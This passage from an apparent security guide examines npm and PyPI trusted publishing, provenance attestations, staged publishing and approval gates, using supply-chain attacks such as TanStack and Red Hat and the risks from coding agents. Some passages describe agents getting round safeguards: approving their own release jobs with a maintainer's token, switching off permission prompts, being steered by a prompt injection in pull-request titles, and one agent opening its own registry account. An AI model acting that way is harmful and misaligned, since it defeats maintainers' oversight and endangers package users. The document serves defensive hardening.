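4. The registry checks the statement against what Ines registered.
5. If everything matches, the registry returns a temporary publish token for quillcount, and the npm program uploads the new version with it.

GitHub signs each statement with a private key, and in step 4 the registry verifies the signature with the matching public key, so nobody can alter or forge a statement without the private key. The registry also checks that the statement hasn't expired and was meant for that registry. Without the recipient check, a cloud service that received a statement from one of Ines's jobs could use it to publish quillcount on npm.

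The registry then compares the identity fields. The table shows an invented statement for quillcount, using field names from GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*.

| Field | Value for quillcount 1.5.0 | Do npm and PyPI compare it? |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | GitHub Actions | Yes |
| `aud` (intended recipient) | The npm registry | Yes, and PyPI would reject this one |
| `iat` and `exp` (issue and expiry) | 10:00 and 10:05 | Yes |
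| `repository` | ines/quillcount | Yes |
| `repository_owner_id`, `repository_id` | 48213, 907716 | PyPI compares the owner's number; npm ties itself to the repository's permanent identity at the first release |
| `workflow_ref` | release.yml, at tag v1.5.0 | The file name |
| `environment` | npm-release | Only if Ines registered one |
| `ref` (branch or tag) | v1.5.0 | Neither has a setting for it |
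| `event_name` | release | Neither has a setting for it |
| `actor` (account that started the run) | ines | Neither has a setting for it |

The last row matters most for agents. Trusted publishing identifies a workflow rather than a person, and Ines can't tell npm to accept only releases she started. Such a setting wouldn't help much anyway, because an agent using Ines's GitHub credentials appears in that field as Ines.

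The ID numbers protect against reused names. If Ines renamed her GitHub account, a stranger could take the old name, create a repository called quillcount and add a workflow called release.yml. Every name in the statement would then match. PyPI stores the account owner's permanent ID number when a maintainer registers a GitHub workflow and compares it with the number in the statement at every release, according to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*. It has no such protection for GitLab, another code-hosting service.

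npm records the repository's permanent identity only when the first release succeeds. A new registration therefore expires unless a release validates it within two days, a limit that npm introduced after a flaw involving reclaimed names had exposed over 1,500 packages, as reported in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

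A package can have up to ten registered workflows. Any one of them can authorise a release, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), so adding a strict workflow doesn't restrict a lax one. Workflows registered on npm since September 3, 2026 can only queue a version for a maintainer's approval, unless Ines separately turns on direct publishing.

### How long the right to publish lasts

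The statement and the token have separate lifetimes. A sample GitHub statement in AWS's *OpenID Connect (OIDC)* expires five minutes after it is issued. PyPI's temporary token lasts at most 15 minutes, while npm's typically lasts one hour.

npm describes these credentials as impossible to extract or reuse, which is too strong. An attacker who intercepts a statement can exchange it for publish tokens until it expires, according to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, which also warns maintainers to protect the temporary tokens from theft. Fifteen minutes is a long time for a script. At the speed of the @antv attack, it would be enough for over 400 releases.

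The small number of packages each token covers limits the damage more. npm issues each temporary token for a single package, so a thief who takes one from quillcount's release job can publish only quillcount. In the model of a worm's spread, k is 1. But many projects release several packages from one repository with one workflow. A PyPI token then covers every project that trusts the workflow, and on npm the job can request a token for each package. If Ines keeps all thirty packages in one repository and releases them with one workflow, k is still 30.

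PyPI exchanges GitHub's statement for a token, rather than accepting the statement directly, partly because a leaked token is easier to detect. All PyPI tokens begin with "pypi-". GitHub searches public repositories for that prefix, and PyPI automatically revokes any token GitHub finds there. A leaked identity statement is much harder to recognise because it looks like a long string of random characters.

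### What a provenance attestation records

A release through trusted publishing usually includes a provenance attestation, a signed record of which repository and workflow built that version. npm creates one automatically when a public package comes from a public repository on GitHub or GitLab. It doesn't yet do so for private repositories or for CircleCI, the third CI service it supports.

The attestation relies on the same kind of identity statement as the release. In npm's GitLab example, the job requests two statements, one addressed to npm and one to Sigstore, a public service for signing software. Anyone can check the signature and see which repository and workflow produced quillcount 1.5.0.

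When Ines publishes from a laptop, npm takes whatever is in the folder on the disk, which may not match the source code in the repository. With an attestation, a suspicious user knows which source code to compare the package with. A missing attestation can also be a warning. It was one reason StepSecurity noticed the unauthorised version of Cline.

But the attestation doesn't show that the code is safe. Suppose an agent adds a line to quillcount that sends users' text to an outside server, and Ines merges the change without noticing. The next release still gets a valid attestation, because the code came from quillcount's repository and its workflow built the release. The attestation is also valid if a malicious build tool alters the program while the workflow is running.

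A project can also turn attestations off with a setting in package.json, the same file that lists its dependencies. An agent that can edit the project can add that setting. Users would notice that the next version had no attestation only if they or their tools looked for one.

### An agent that looks for a token on the laptop

Trusted publishing helps most against an agent that can read files. The temporary token exists only on the CI server and only during the release. If Ines has revoked her older tokens, an agent on her laptop can search .npmrc, .pypirc and every environment variable without finding a token that can publish. A careless skill then can't print a publish token into the agent's context, and a worm on the laptop can't steal one, which lowers c in the model.

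Trusted publishing also leaves no publish token in a repository's stored secrets, which anyone with write access to the repository can usually read. The person who stole Cline's npm token probably held it for about two weeks before using it, but a temporary npm token would have expired after about an hour.

The laptop may still hold GitHub credentials and an npm login session. An agent might be able to use the session to register a workflow of its own. Registering requires a second factor, but here too npm lets maintainers skip it for five minutes, so that they can set up many packages at once. npm estimates that a script can set up about 80 packages in that time.

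If Ines accepts the offer while an agent is running, the agent could register another repository with npm as a trusted publisher. That would be worse than a single bad release, because a registration that has produced a release stays valid until somebody removes it. On PyPI, a registration belongs to the project and remains after the maintainer who created it leaves. Maintainers should therefore review the list of trusted workflows as well as the list of people.

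### An agent that can start the release workflow

Trusted publishing limits an agent much less if the agent can use Ines's GitHub credentials, because it can still start a release by pushing a tag. In *npm Trusted PublishingでOIDCを使ってトークンレスでCIからnpmパッケージを公開する*, the JavaScript developer azu (2025) points out that if a project publishes whenever a maintainer merges a release proposal, rights on GitHub become rights to publish on npm.

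Strict conditions on when a workflow starts offer little protection if the agent can edit the workflow. According to PyPI, anyone who can commit to a repository without review can, by default, change the release workflow so that it starts on other events. The agent would have to edit the registered file, because a new workflow under another name would put that name in the statement and not match the registration. Protecting only the main branch isn't enough, because the registries check the workflow's file name but not its branch.

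Ines can close most of these routes with three settings. She registers the environment npm-release with npm, so that npm rejects any statement that doesn't include it. On GitHub, she allows only tags beginning with "v" to use this environment, and adds a tag protection rule so that only maintainers can create those tags. If an agent without a maintainer's rights changes release.yml on another branch, GitHub blocks the job if it requests the environment, and npm rejects it otherwise. An environment can also require a named reviewer to approve each run.

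All three settings fail if the agent uses Ines's credentials, because Ines is a maintainer and is allowed to create the tag. With an administrator's credentials, the agent could even change the rules. The agent therefore needs its own identity, with fewer rights than Ines has.

The safest arrangement is probably to give the agent a separate GitHub account without write access to quillcount. The agent works in a fork, its own copy of the repository, and proposes changes from there. GitHub doesn't issue identity statements to workflows that run on proposals from forks, except those triggered by `pull_request_target`, which run with the main repository's rights. PyPI considers that trigger dangerous by design. The drawback of this arrangement is that Ines has to merge every change herself, including trivial ones.

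A maintainer who works alone might be better off without CI publishing. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, points out that publishing from CI adds risk, and it favours manual releases for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. The argument is stronger when an agent runs on the maintainer's laptop. If Ines publishes by hand with a hardware key and keeps no tokens, the agent can't publish unless she touches the key. She would lose that protection if she moved to trusted publishing with direct releases and let the agent push tags.

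On the other hand, a manual release comes from a folder that the agent can change, on a machine where it runs every day, and no outsider can check how Ines built it. Larger projects can't easily rely on manual releases, because several people need to publish. If a project already publishes from CI with a stored token, the agent can start the workflow either way, but trusted publishing at least removes the token.

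### An agent inside the release job

An agent that runs inside the release job is in the strongest position, because it can request the publishing right itself. GitHub gives the whole job permission to request statements, so every program that runs in it, including dependencies' install scripts, build tools and tests, can request one addressed to any recipient.

npm's own example is weaker in this respect than it looks. Its single job installs the dependencies, builds the package, runs the tests and publishes. The workflow file also sets `id-token: write` at the top, so any job Ines adds later gets the permission too, unless she overrides it. If she adds a job in which an agent repairs failing tests, that agent can request the right to publish quillcount.

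PyPI recommends dividing the work between two jobs. For quillcount, they would look like this:

- The build job copies the repository, installs the dependencies, runs the tests and packs the archive. It has no permission to request a statement.
- The publishing job fetches the finished archive and uploads it. It has the permission, but it installs no dependencies and runs none of quillcount's code.

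Each job runs on a fresh server, so a malicious program in the build job can't wait there for the publishing job to start. The permission belongs in the settings of the publishing job alone.

This separation protects the right to publish but not the contents of the archive. A program in the build job can still change what the publishing job uploads, and the registry will accept it. An agent therefore shouldn't run in the build job either. It can work in a separate workflow that only proposes changes, which somebody reviews before they go into a release.

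The two jobs must not share anything that a less trusted job can change. The Cline attacker probably reached the nightly release through the shared cache, and npm's example turns off package caching to avoid this risk. GitHub says that in June 2026 it began restricting cache access to read-only for workflows that outsiders can trigger. This would probably have blocked the route through Cline's issue-sorting agent, but it would not block a route through a job that can still write to the cache.

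PyPI advises maintainers to let a person or piece of code start the trusted workflow only if they would also give it their publish token. Few maintainers would paste that token into an agent's instructions, but many might let the agent push to the branch that releases their package.

### Tokens that stay behind

Setting up trusted publishing doesn't turn off the older ways to publish. When GitHub announced the feature for npm in July 2025, it wrote that npm would accept releases only from the authorised workflow. According to the current documentation, npm still accepts tokens and manual releases too, so an agent or a thief who finds a forgotten token on the laptop can publish as before.

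A forgotten token in the CI settings can also hide a mistake in the registration. npm doesn't check the registration when Ines saves it, so a misspelled file name would cause an error only at the next release. But the npm program tries trusted publishing first and falls back to a token if it finds one, so Quillcount's releases could keep succeeding with the old token while Ines believes she has stopped using it. To test trusted publishing, she has to remove the token from the workflow first.

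Once a release has succeeded without the token, Ines can turn on the package setting that disallows tokens. This setting doesn't affect trusted workflows. She should then revoke the old tokens, because the setting covers only quillcount and a broad token might still publish her other packages.

Some projects have had good reasons to keep a token. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted workflow per package, so a project with separate workflows for stable and test versions needed a token for one of them. npm's trusted publishing also doesn't work on CI servers that a company runs itself. Projects that depend on private packages still need a token to install them, as Datadog Security Labs notes. A read-only token is enough for that. If a project uses its old publishing token instead, every install script can read that token again.

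### The first release of a new package

npm can't register a trusted workflow for a package that doesn't exist yet, so the first version has to arrive some other way. WordPress' *Releasing packages* tells its developers to log in on their own machine, publish the new package by hand and then set up trusted publishing on npm's website. Other projects first publish an almost empty placeholder, and azu has written a tool that does this with a package containing only a description.

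Staged publishing now offers another way to register the workflow for a new package. When Ines puts its first version in the approval queue, npm immediately publishes a placeholder numbered 0.0.0-stage under the package's name, and she can then register the workflow. The real version stays hidden until she approves it with her second factor.

However, putting a version in the queue doesn't require a second factor. An agent that shares Ines's login session could apparently create new package names without asking her, although it couldn't release its own code under them. A placeholder does little harm, but its name would be public and belong to Ines's account.

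PyPI instead lets a maintainer register a "pending publisher" for a project that doesn't exist yet, and the workflow's first upload then creates the project (*Securing your Package Ecosystem with Trusted Publishing*, PackagingCon, 2023). A new Python package therefore never needs a token, even for the first upload, which would otherwise require a broad one.

Some developers have an agent publish the first release of an npm package. *Publish Placeholder Package*, a skill from the developers of the web framework Remix, instructs a coding agent to publish version 0.0.0 of a new package so that the developers can then set up trusted publishing. If the agent uses a login session, npm still requires a person to provide the second factor. If a developer gives the agent a bypass-2FA token to avoid that interruption, the agent has a stored token again, and a token that can create a new package may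 well work for existing packages too.

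## How have attackers published through trusted publishing?

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 infected versions of packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. They used TanStack's own release workflow and didn't need to steal an npm token. All 84 versions had valid provenance attestations.

Attackers also released malware through the workflows of Red Hat, AsyncAPI and others in 2026, but they used stolen GitHub credentials instead of breaking into a running job. Researchers separately found that npm could treat a stranger's repository as a maintainer's.

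### TanStack: malware inside the release job

The attack on TanStack was part of Mini Shai-Hulud, a campaign against npm and PyPI packages that began on April 29, 2026, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. The attack started with a pull request, which anyone with a GitHub account can open. One of TanStack's workflows automatically ran the code in pull requests. Because the workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, the attacker's code ran with the main repository's rights.

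According to SLSA (2026), a project that maintains a standard for secure builds, the attacker's code then put altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow ran, it loaded those files, and the attacker's code started inside a job that was allowed to request identity statements. The code read GitHub's identity statement from the server's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

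TanStack's workflow was supposed to publish only under certain conditions. The attacker's code bypassed them by publishing without the workflow's own publishing step. Two runs failed after a test detected a problem, but the malware had already published infected versions during both.

The 84 versions covered 42 packages, so each run probably infected every package once. The releases took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarises TanStack's postmortem. That is about one release every four seconds, so the temporary tokens' expiry made no difference.

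An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, and TanStack deprecated the infected versions within the hour, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. Deprecating a version only adds a warning, so people could still install the infected versions until npm removed the files later that evening.

The worm had spread by then. In *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, NewMaxx (2026) counted at least 169 packages and 373 versions on npm and PyPI by the next day, but warned that totals differ between trackers. The affected packages include some from the AI company Mistral and 65 from the automation company UiPath. The attack also led to a ransom incident at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage was limited to its GitHub environment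 and that nobody had reached customers' production systems.

In June, GitHub changed its standard tool for copying a repository so that it no longer fetches code from a stranger's fork in workflows started by commonly exploited triggers. This change and the new limits on who can write to the cache would each probably have stopped the attack. But maintainers can turn off the restriction on forks, and they have a reason to if their workflow exists to test strangers' code.

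The attack on Cline took almost the same route, from a minor workflow through a shared cache to a job that could publish. Trusted publishing alone would not have stopped the attack, but the attacker would have had to publish almost immediately.

### Publishing with a stolen GitHub credential

On June 1, 2026, somebody using a maintainer's GitHub account published infected versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages. According to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), Red Hat had protected its main branch against unreviewed changes, but the attacker created new branches instead, each with a fake release workflow under the file name that npm trusted. Each workflow started as soon as the attacker pushed it, and npm accepted its identity because npm doesn't check the branch. The nine branches that Boost Security recovered each existed for 1 to 73 seconds.

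An environment restricted to release branches would have blocked this. Boost Security infers from the successful releases that Red Hat hadn't required one, but it hasn't seen the settings on npm.

The attacker used the maintainer's account for about nine and a half hours. npm removed the infected versions, but this didn't end the attacker's access to GitHub. Later that day, the attacker added files to ordinary working branches. These files would start malware when somebody opened the project in VS Code or began a Claude Code session there. Boost Security suspects that the credentials came from the maintainer's computer, partly because the account pushed to seven branches in four repositories within ten seconds.

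In a smaller attack in September, the attacker went through the main branch to put GHAPPIER in dforge-mcp, a package that runs an MCP server, which gives AI models access to outside tools. GHAPPIER is a loader, a small program that fetches and starts other malware. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the analysis by the security company CloudSEK.

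The attacker could already push to the project's main branch. They changed three lines so that every push started the release workflow, and 14 minutes later they made a second change that let the workflow publish unattended. The first malicious version was broken and couldn't be installed, but the second was the current version for almost 36 minutes. Its loader ran when somebody started the MCP server, so npm 12's block on install scripts would not have stopped it.

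CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm. The attacker did only what the maintainer's account was allowed to do. How the attacker got that access is unknown, though CloudSEK suspects an infected developer machine.

An attacker stole a bot's token from AsyncAPI, a set of open-source developer tools. White Cloud Security's *AsyncAPI CI/CD Compromise* reports that the attacker opened dozens of pull requests to hide the one used to steal the token. The attacker then used the token to push malicious code to a branch from which the project released its packages, and the project's own workflow published five infected versions with valid attestations. A coding agent that pushes changes under its own account may hold a very similar token.

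### What the attestations could and couldn't reveal

These attestations were all genuine and correctly recorded which repository and workflow had built each package. The Red Hat ones even recorded the short-lived branches. A user who checked only that an attestation was valid would have accepted every infected version.

Some other checks would have caught some of the attacks.

| Check on a new version | Attacks it would have revealed |
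|---|---|
| The attestation is valid | None |
| It contains the expected repository and workflow name | None |
| It contains a normal release branch | Red Hat |
| The workflow run ended successfully | TanStack |
| Somebody else gets the same package by building the source on the main branch | TanStack and Red Hat, but not GHAPPIER |

The last check works only if a project's build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical package. It can't reveal malicious code already in the source, as in GHAPPIER.

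SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed workflow run has published something, and estimates that this could have shortened the TanStack exposure by hours. That estimate seems optimistic, because an outsider noticed the attack in under half an hour, and most of the delay was between then and npm removing the files.

npm's attestations reach Level 2 of SLSA's build standard, according to SLSA, although several reports described TanStack's as meeting Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't alter another's cache or reach the signing credentials. Isolation would have blocked the route through TanStack's cache, but it would not have helped against GHAPPIER, where the source itself was malicious.

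### SlugFest: the right name, the wrong repository

Because of the SlugFest flaw, npm would have trusted a repository that had never belonged to the package's maintainer. Bloom Security found the flaw and reported it to GitHub on June 6, 2026. The name comes from "slug", GitHub's word for an owner's name combined with a repository's name.

According to The Hacker News, npm checked only the repository's slug until a registration's first successful release. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository before then, a stranger who claimed the old slug could publish the package.

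A registration can easily stay unused, because releases keep succeeding if an old token still works. If the maintainer later moves the repository to another account, the registration still contains the old account name.

Zorz reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) that Bloom found over 1,500 packages that a stranger could have taken over. Together they had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. GitHub blocks the reuse of repository names that had more than 100 clones in the week before the owner's account was renamed or deleted. Bloom counted only names that a stranger could claim.

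Bloom tested the whole attack on a package of its own, and the resulting version had a valid attestation. Nobody knows whether a real attacker ever used the flaw.

Agents could make such a takeover spread further. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo reports in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (2026) that Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, which was open to takeover but not necessarily infected.

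### The 48-hour rule

GitHub announced its fix, the 48-hour limit for a new registration's first release, on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. A stranger can therefore exploit an abandoned name only if the maintainer gives it up within two days of registering it and before the first release. The Hacker News reports that small edits to the registration don't restart the 48 hours, but changing the repository requires a new registration.

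Zorz points out that GitHub hasn't said whether registrations that had already produced a release were retroactively tied to permanent identities. This would have been unnecessary if npm was already recording the identity at the first release, as Bloom's researcher says.

The rule is mildly inconvenient for packages with few releases. If Ines publishes quillcount twice a year, she should now register the workflow just before a release, or she will have to register it again. Registering just before a release also lets her find any mistake in the registration immediately.

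It doesn't remove old registrations that a project's maintainers have forgotten. If quillcount was published from a test repository last year, that repository can still publish it today, and so can anyone who gains control of its workflow. Ines has to find and delete such registrations herself.

npm could also have recorded the repository's permanent number at registration. Trigger.dev, a service that runs background tasks for developers, added a similar system in November 2026 that allows this. According to Arderne (2026), in *Trusted publishing for GitHub Actions*, its customers can also restrict releases to one branch or tag, which is the setting that Red Hat's packages needed. It rejects `pull_request_target` entirely. Trigger.dev serves far fewer projects than npm and had no old registrations to preserve, so it could be strict from the start.

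### Can these credentials be stolen and reused?

When GitHub (2025) announced trusted publishing for npm, it wrote that the credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". npm still makes this claim in nearly the same words.

The TanStack attack showed that extraction is possible, since the malware read the identity statement from memory. The claim that these credentials can't be reused is true only in a narrow sense. Someone who finds one in a log file a week later can't publish with it, because it will have expired. But malware that takes a fresh one can publish dozens of packages before it expires, without copying it to another machine.

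The Red Hat and GHAPPIER attackers had even less need to extract anything, because they changed the workflow and GitHub and npm issued it fresh credentials as usual. An attacker can't use these credentials after they expire, and can use them only for packages that trust the workflow.

### What trusted publishing still prevents

Suppose quillcount's release job runs for ten minutes once a week. Even if the last temporary token stays valid for another hour, a credential that can publish quillcount exists for only 70 minutes a week, or 0.7% of the time. A thief who breaks in at a random moment will almost certainly find no valid credential, whereas they would always find one if the project stored a permanently valid token.

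This calculation doesn't apply to malware in quillcount's build tools. The release job installs and runs those tools itself, so the malware runs during every release.

Trusted publishing works best against attacks that depend on a collection of stolen tokens. The @antv attackers may have used one token to infect 323 packages. If those packages had accepted only trusted publishing, the attackers would have needed control of the projects' repositories or release jobs. With trusted publishing, the npm tokens that were still valid a week after Shai-Hulud 2.0 would not have existed.

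Harness' *ChainDrop npm Worm Shows Why Valid Provenance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes ChainDrop as a worm that spread through legitimate publishing workflows. That fits the first eleven packages, but the worm infected the other 433 mainly by using stored tokens. Trusted publishing with tokens disallowed would probably have prevented much of the outbreak, but not the first eleven infections.

In June 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed IronWorm, a worm that uses trusted publishing to spread, according to Zero Hunt's *IronWorm npm*. Such a worm has to reach a project's release process, which is harder than finding a token in a file on a laptop.

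Adnan Khan, who found the Cline flaw, said of the Red Hat attack that trusted publishing just turns GitHub's access tokens "into the new npm token" (quoted by Boost Security). He is largely right about how long an attacker's access lasts. The npm credentials in the Red Hat attack were short-lived, but the attacker kept GitHub access and so could get new ones for over nine hours.

Khan's remark is less fair for projects that used to store a publish token in CI, because an attacker with write access to the repository could usually read that token. Trusted publishing removed the route that needed only a stolen npm token, while the route through repository access already existed.

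Publishing through a workflow also leaves evidence that uploading from an attacker's own computer with a stolen token does not. The Red Hat attacker deleted the branches within seconds, but the branch names remain in the public log of attestations.

Maintainers' computers are worth attacking because they often store GitHub credentials. The blog Adventures in Nodeland describes a campaign that tried to persuade maintainers, including the blog's author, to install fake review software. The targets also included maintainers of Lodash, dotenv and Express, all very widely used packages.

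A narrower GitHub credential would have stopped some of the attacks above. The Red Hat and GHAPPIER attackers both had to edit a workflow file, which they couldn't have done with a fine-grained token that lacked permission to change workflows. That restriction wouldn't have stopped the AsyncAPI attacker, who only had to push ordinary code to a branch from which the existing workflow released automatically.

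### What this means for an agent in a release job

An agent that runs in a release job with permission to request identity statements has the same publishing power as the TanStack malware. If the agent can run commands, it can publish before the job reaches its publishing step, even if the tests haven't passed, and the package will have a valid attestation.

Suppose Ines releases all thirty of her packages with one workflow and adds an agent to write the release notes. The agent reads the titles of recent pull requests, some of which strangers wrote. A prompt injection in one title could lead the agent to publish altered versions of all thirty packages, which would take about two minutes at the speed of the TanStack attack.

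Ines can avoid that risk by having the agent write the notes after the release, in a separate workflow that can't request a statement. If the notes must be written before the release, she can run the agent in an earlier workflow and copy only the finished text into the release.

npm now blocks one dangerous arrangement automatically. Many projects let people call an agent by mentioning it in a comment on an issue. Since October 2026, npm has refused trusted publishing from workflows that such comments start, as it already did for `pull_request_target`, according to The Hacker News. The agent in such a workflow can't publish directly, even if somebody gives it the permission by mistake.

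This rule would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the outsider's workflow only altered the cache and the normal release workflow published the packages.

Restricting the release job's network access wouldn't solve the problem either, because the job has to reach npm, so an agent or malware inside it can too. GitHub is testing a tool that logs where CI jobs send data, and plans to let projects block unwanted connections. That could stop malware from sending stolen secrets to an unknown server.

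PyPI recommends separate build and publishing jobs, which offer better protection. If TanStack had used them, the malware would have started in the build job, which would have had no permission to publish. The tests failed in both runs, so the publishing job would not have started. Malware that didn't break the tests could still have infected TanStack's next release.

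## What does human approval of a release stop?

With npm's staged publishing, a workflow uploads a version, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. If TanStack's workflow had only been able to stage new versions, the 84 infected ones would have waited for a maintainer instead of reaching users. npm made staged publishing generally available later that month.

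GitHub has given two reasons for the approval step. *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) described it as a review period in which teams could catch unintended changes. At the launch, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* emphasised "proof of presence", meaning that a person takes part in every release. A maintainer who approves a release without looking at it has taken part but has not reviewed the changes.

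### From the queue to the public

To use the queue, Ines replaces `npm publish` in quillcount's release workflow with `npm stage publish`. npm offers six commands for staged versions.

| Command | What it does | Needs a second factor? |
|---|---|---|
| `npm stage publish` | Uploads a version to the queue | No |
| `npm stage list` | Lists the waiting versions | No |
| `npm stage view` | Shows the details of one version | No |
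| `npm stage download` | Fetches the archive for inspection | No |
| `npm stage approve` | Releases the version | Yes |
| `npm stage reject` | Deletes the version from the queue | Yes |

Any type of token can upload to the queue, but a CI job's temporary token can't run the other five commands, so a workflow can't approve its own upload. Ines or another maintainer with publishing rights has to approve it, on the command line or on npm's website.

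The public can't see a new version of quillcount before it is approved. If a package is brand new, the public sees only a placeholder that reserves its name. Maintainers can see the package's name, the version number, the label it will get (such as "latest"), who uploaded it, and its SHASUM, a short fingerprint computed from the archive. They can also download the archive and read it.

A queued version takes up its version number. If an agent queues an unwanted quillcount 1.5.1, Ines has to reject it or number her own release 1.5.2, which is annoying but harmless.

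### Ways around the queue

npm's manual warns that adding staged publishing "does not make your account or org more secure". Ordinary publishing keeps working alongside the queue, so a thief with a bypass-2FA token can ignore it. To close that route, Ines has to limit her trusted workflows to staging and turn on the package setting that disallows tokens.

Since September, newly registered workflows have had the first setting by default, and GitHub recommends keeping it. Older registrations didn't change. According to npm, a workflow registered before May 20, 2026 can publish directly and can't use the queue until a maintainer changes its permissions. Early adopters of trusted publishing therefore have weaker protection unless they have changed those permissions.

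With both settings on, staging would have stopped the Red Hat and GHAPPIER attackers, given the access they are known to have had. They controlled GitHub accounts and rewrote the release workflows. But npm stores the staging rule and requires a second factor on npm to change it, so the attackers could not have changed the rule by editing files on GitHub.

Adnan Khan urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn on staged publishing, and described its effect as "Shai-Hulud? Denied." InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) contrasts this with a comment on the forum Hacker News by a user called weinzierl, who called staging a band-aid that might even do harm in the long run. Another user replied that staging ends a whole class of attacks that take over CI.

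The reply is right about CI, but approval leaves other attacks possible. Staging would have done little to protect axios if the attackers could pass the second-factor check from the maintainer's laptop. An agent that opens its own account, as Claude Mythos 5 did on PyPI, would approve its own releases. The staging queue also doesn't cover the files that ChainDrop added to GitHub repositories.

GitHub advises approving from a trusted device. For Ines, that could be a phone or a second computer that runs no agent. Malware on her usual laptop could alter the archive she downloads to inspect, so she would approve something different from what she read.

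### The malware scan before approval

npm also scans new versions for malware before anyone can install them. This normally takes about five minutes, but it can take 15 or more, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). npm then releases the version, holds it for manual review or blocks it. Since September, the approval button for a queued version has stayed disabled until the scan ends, so a hurried maintainer can't get ahead of it.

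Nobody outside GitHub knows how much malware the scan catches. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the scan but criticises GitHub for publishing neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. OpenSourceMalware doubts that people can still confirm each finding if the scan takes five minutes, so it concludes that npm now blocks some packages automatically. It also expects the scan to recognise known malware but miss packages that fetch the harmful part later.

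Later attacks give this view some support. ChainDrop struck a week after GitHub announced the scan. The announcement gave no start date, so either the scan wasn't running yet or it missed the infected versions. By September GitHub was describing the scan as in place, yet GHAPPIER still reached users. GHAPPIER is a loader, the type of malware OpenSourceMalware expected to get through.

Even when the scan works badly, the queue lets Ines reject a version before anybody has installed it. If a version is published directly, the commands for deprecating and withdrawing it don't work while npm scans it, so if Ines notices an upload she didn't make, she can't act until it becomes available.

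### Approving the job before it runs

GitHub has an older approval step that comes earlier in the process. Ines can add required reviewers to the npm-release environment that her publishing job uses. When someone pushes a release tag, the job waits until a reviewer approves it. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, she can list up to six people or teams, and one approval is enough. Before approval, the job can't read the environment's secrets. It also can't request an identity statement, because it hasn't started.

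The reviewer approves a job before it runs, so if that job both builds and publishes the package, there is no archive to inspect yet. Approving an ordinary TanStack release would have started the job containing the malware, and the malware could then have published the infected versions as it did. npm's queue comes after the build, so it would have held those versions back.

An agent can also get through this approval step more easily. GitHub's API lets a required reviewer approve a waiting job with an access token, according to Aprovan Labs' copy of the documentation. An agent that has one of Ines's tokens with the right permissions could push the tag and then approve the job without anyone touching a security key.

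GitHub has a setting that prevents users from approving jobs they started. This works well if the agent has its own GitHub account and no access to Ines's credentials, because the agent starts the release and Ines approves it. Ines is then the only person reviewing the release, although GitHub says the setting ensures that more than one person does.

By default, administrators can skip the reviewers. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes a button that starts all waiting jobs once the administrator types a comment. Ines can turn off this bypass, though an agent with her administrator rights could presumably turn it back on. On GitHub's cheaper plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories.

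### What PyPI offers instead

PyPI has no approval queue, so Python projects depend on GitHub's approval step or a similar one at GitLab. PyPI recommends a dedicated environment with manual approvers, as does snarky.ca's *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely*. The Zope Foundation, which maintains Python web software, added a "pypi" environment to all its active repositories in May 2026. Zope Foundation's *Other topics* tells maintainers of new repositories to add required reviewers to that environment.

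This protects only releases that go through the workflow. Someone who uploads with an old PyPI token never meets the reviewer.

PyPI may eventually get staged releases, but they won't necessarily require human approval. *PEP 694* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022), which is still a draft, proposes letting a maintainer upload all the files of a release, test them through a private link and then publish them together. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (July 2026) reported that staged previews still depended on that proposal.

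Under the draft, anyone allowed to upload to a project may also publish the files waiting there, including those others uploaded. One example in the draft is a workflow that uploads a release, installs it as a test and automatically publishes it if the test passes. This would catch broken packages, but a worm with a stolen token could still upload and publish, in two steps instead of one. The draft allows registries to add stricter rules, so PyPI could do so.

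### Permission prompts on the agent's machine

The third gate is the prompt in the agent's own software, such as the one Claude Code shows in Manual mode before it runs `npm publish`. The prompt appears early enough to stop the agent from publishing by mistake, and it needs no change to quillcount's settings.

But the prompt is on the same machine as the agent, and neither npm nor GitHub can check whether Ines saw one. The Nx malware started its victims' agents with approval prompts switched off. A worm that finds a token on the laptop can use it without the agent, so it never triggers a prompt.

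| Gate | Who enforces it | What waits | Could an agent on Ines's laptop answer it? | Could the agent remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm's queue | npm | The finished package | Only if it can use Ines's second factor | Only if it can use Ines's second factor |
| Required reviewer | GitHub | The job that will publish | Yes, with a reviewer's GitHub token | Yes, with an administrator's credentials |
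| Permission prompt | The agent's software | One command | Not normally, but it may find a command that Ines has already allowed | Possibly, by changing its settings or starting a second agent without prompts |

The first row assumes that Ines has blocked the ways to bypass the queue and hasn't recently told npm to skip 2FA checks for five minutes.

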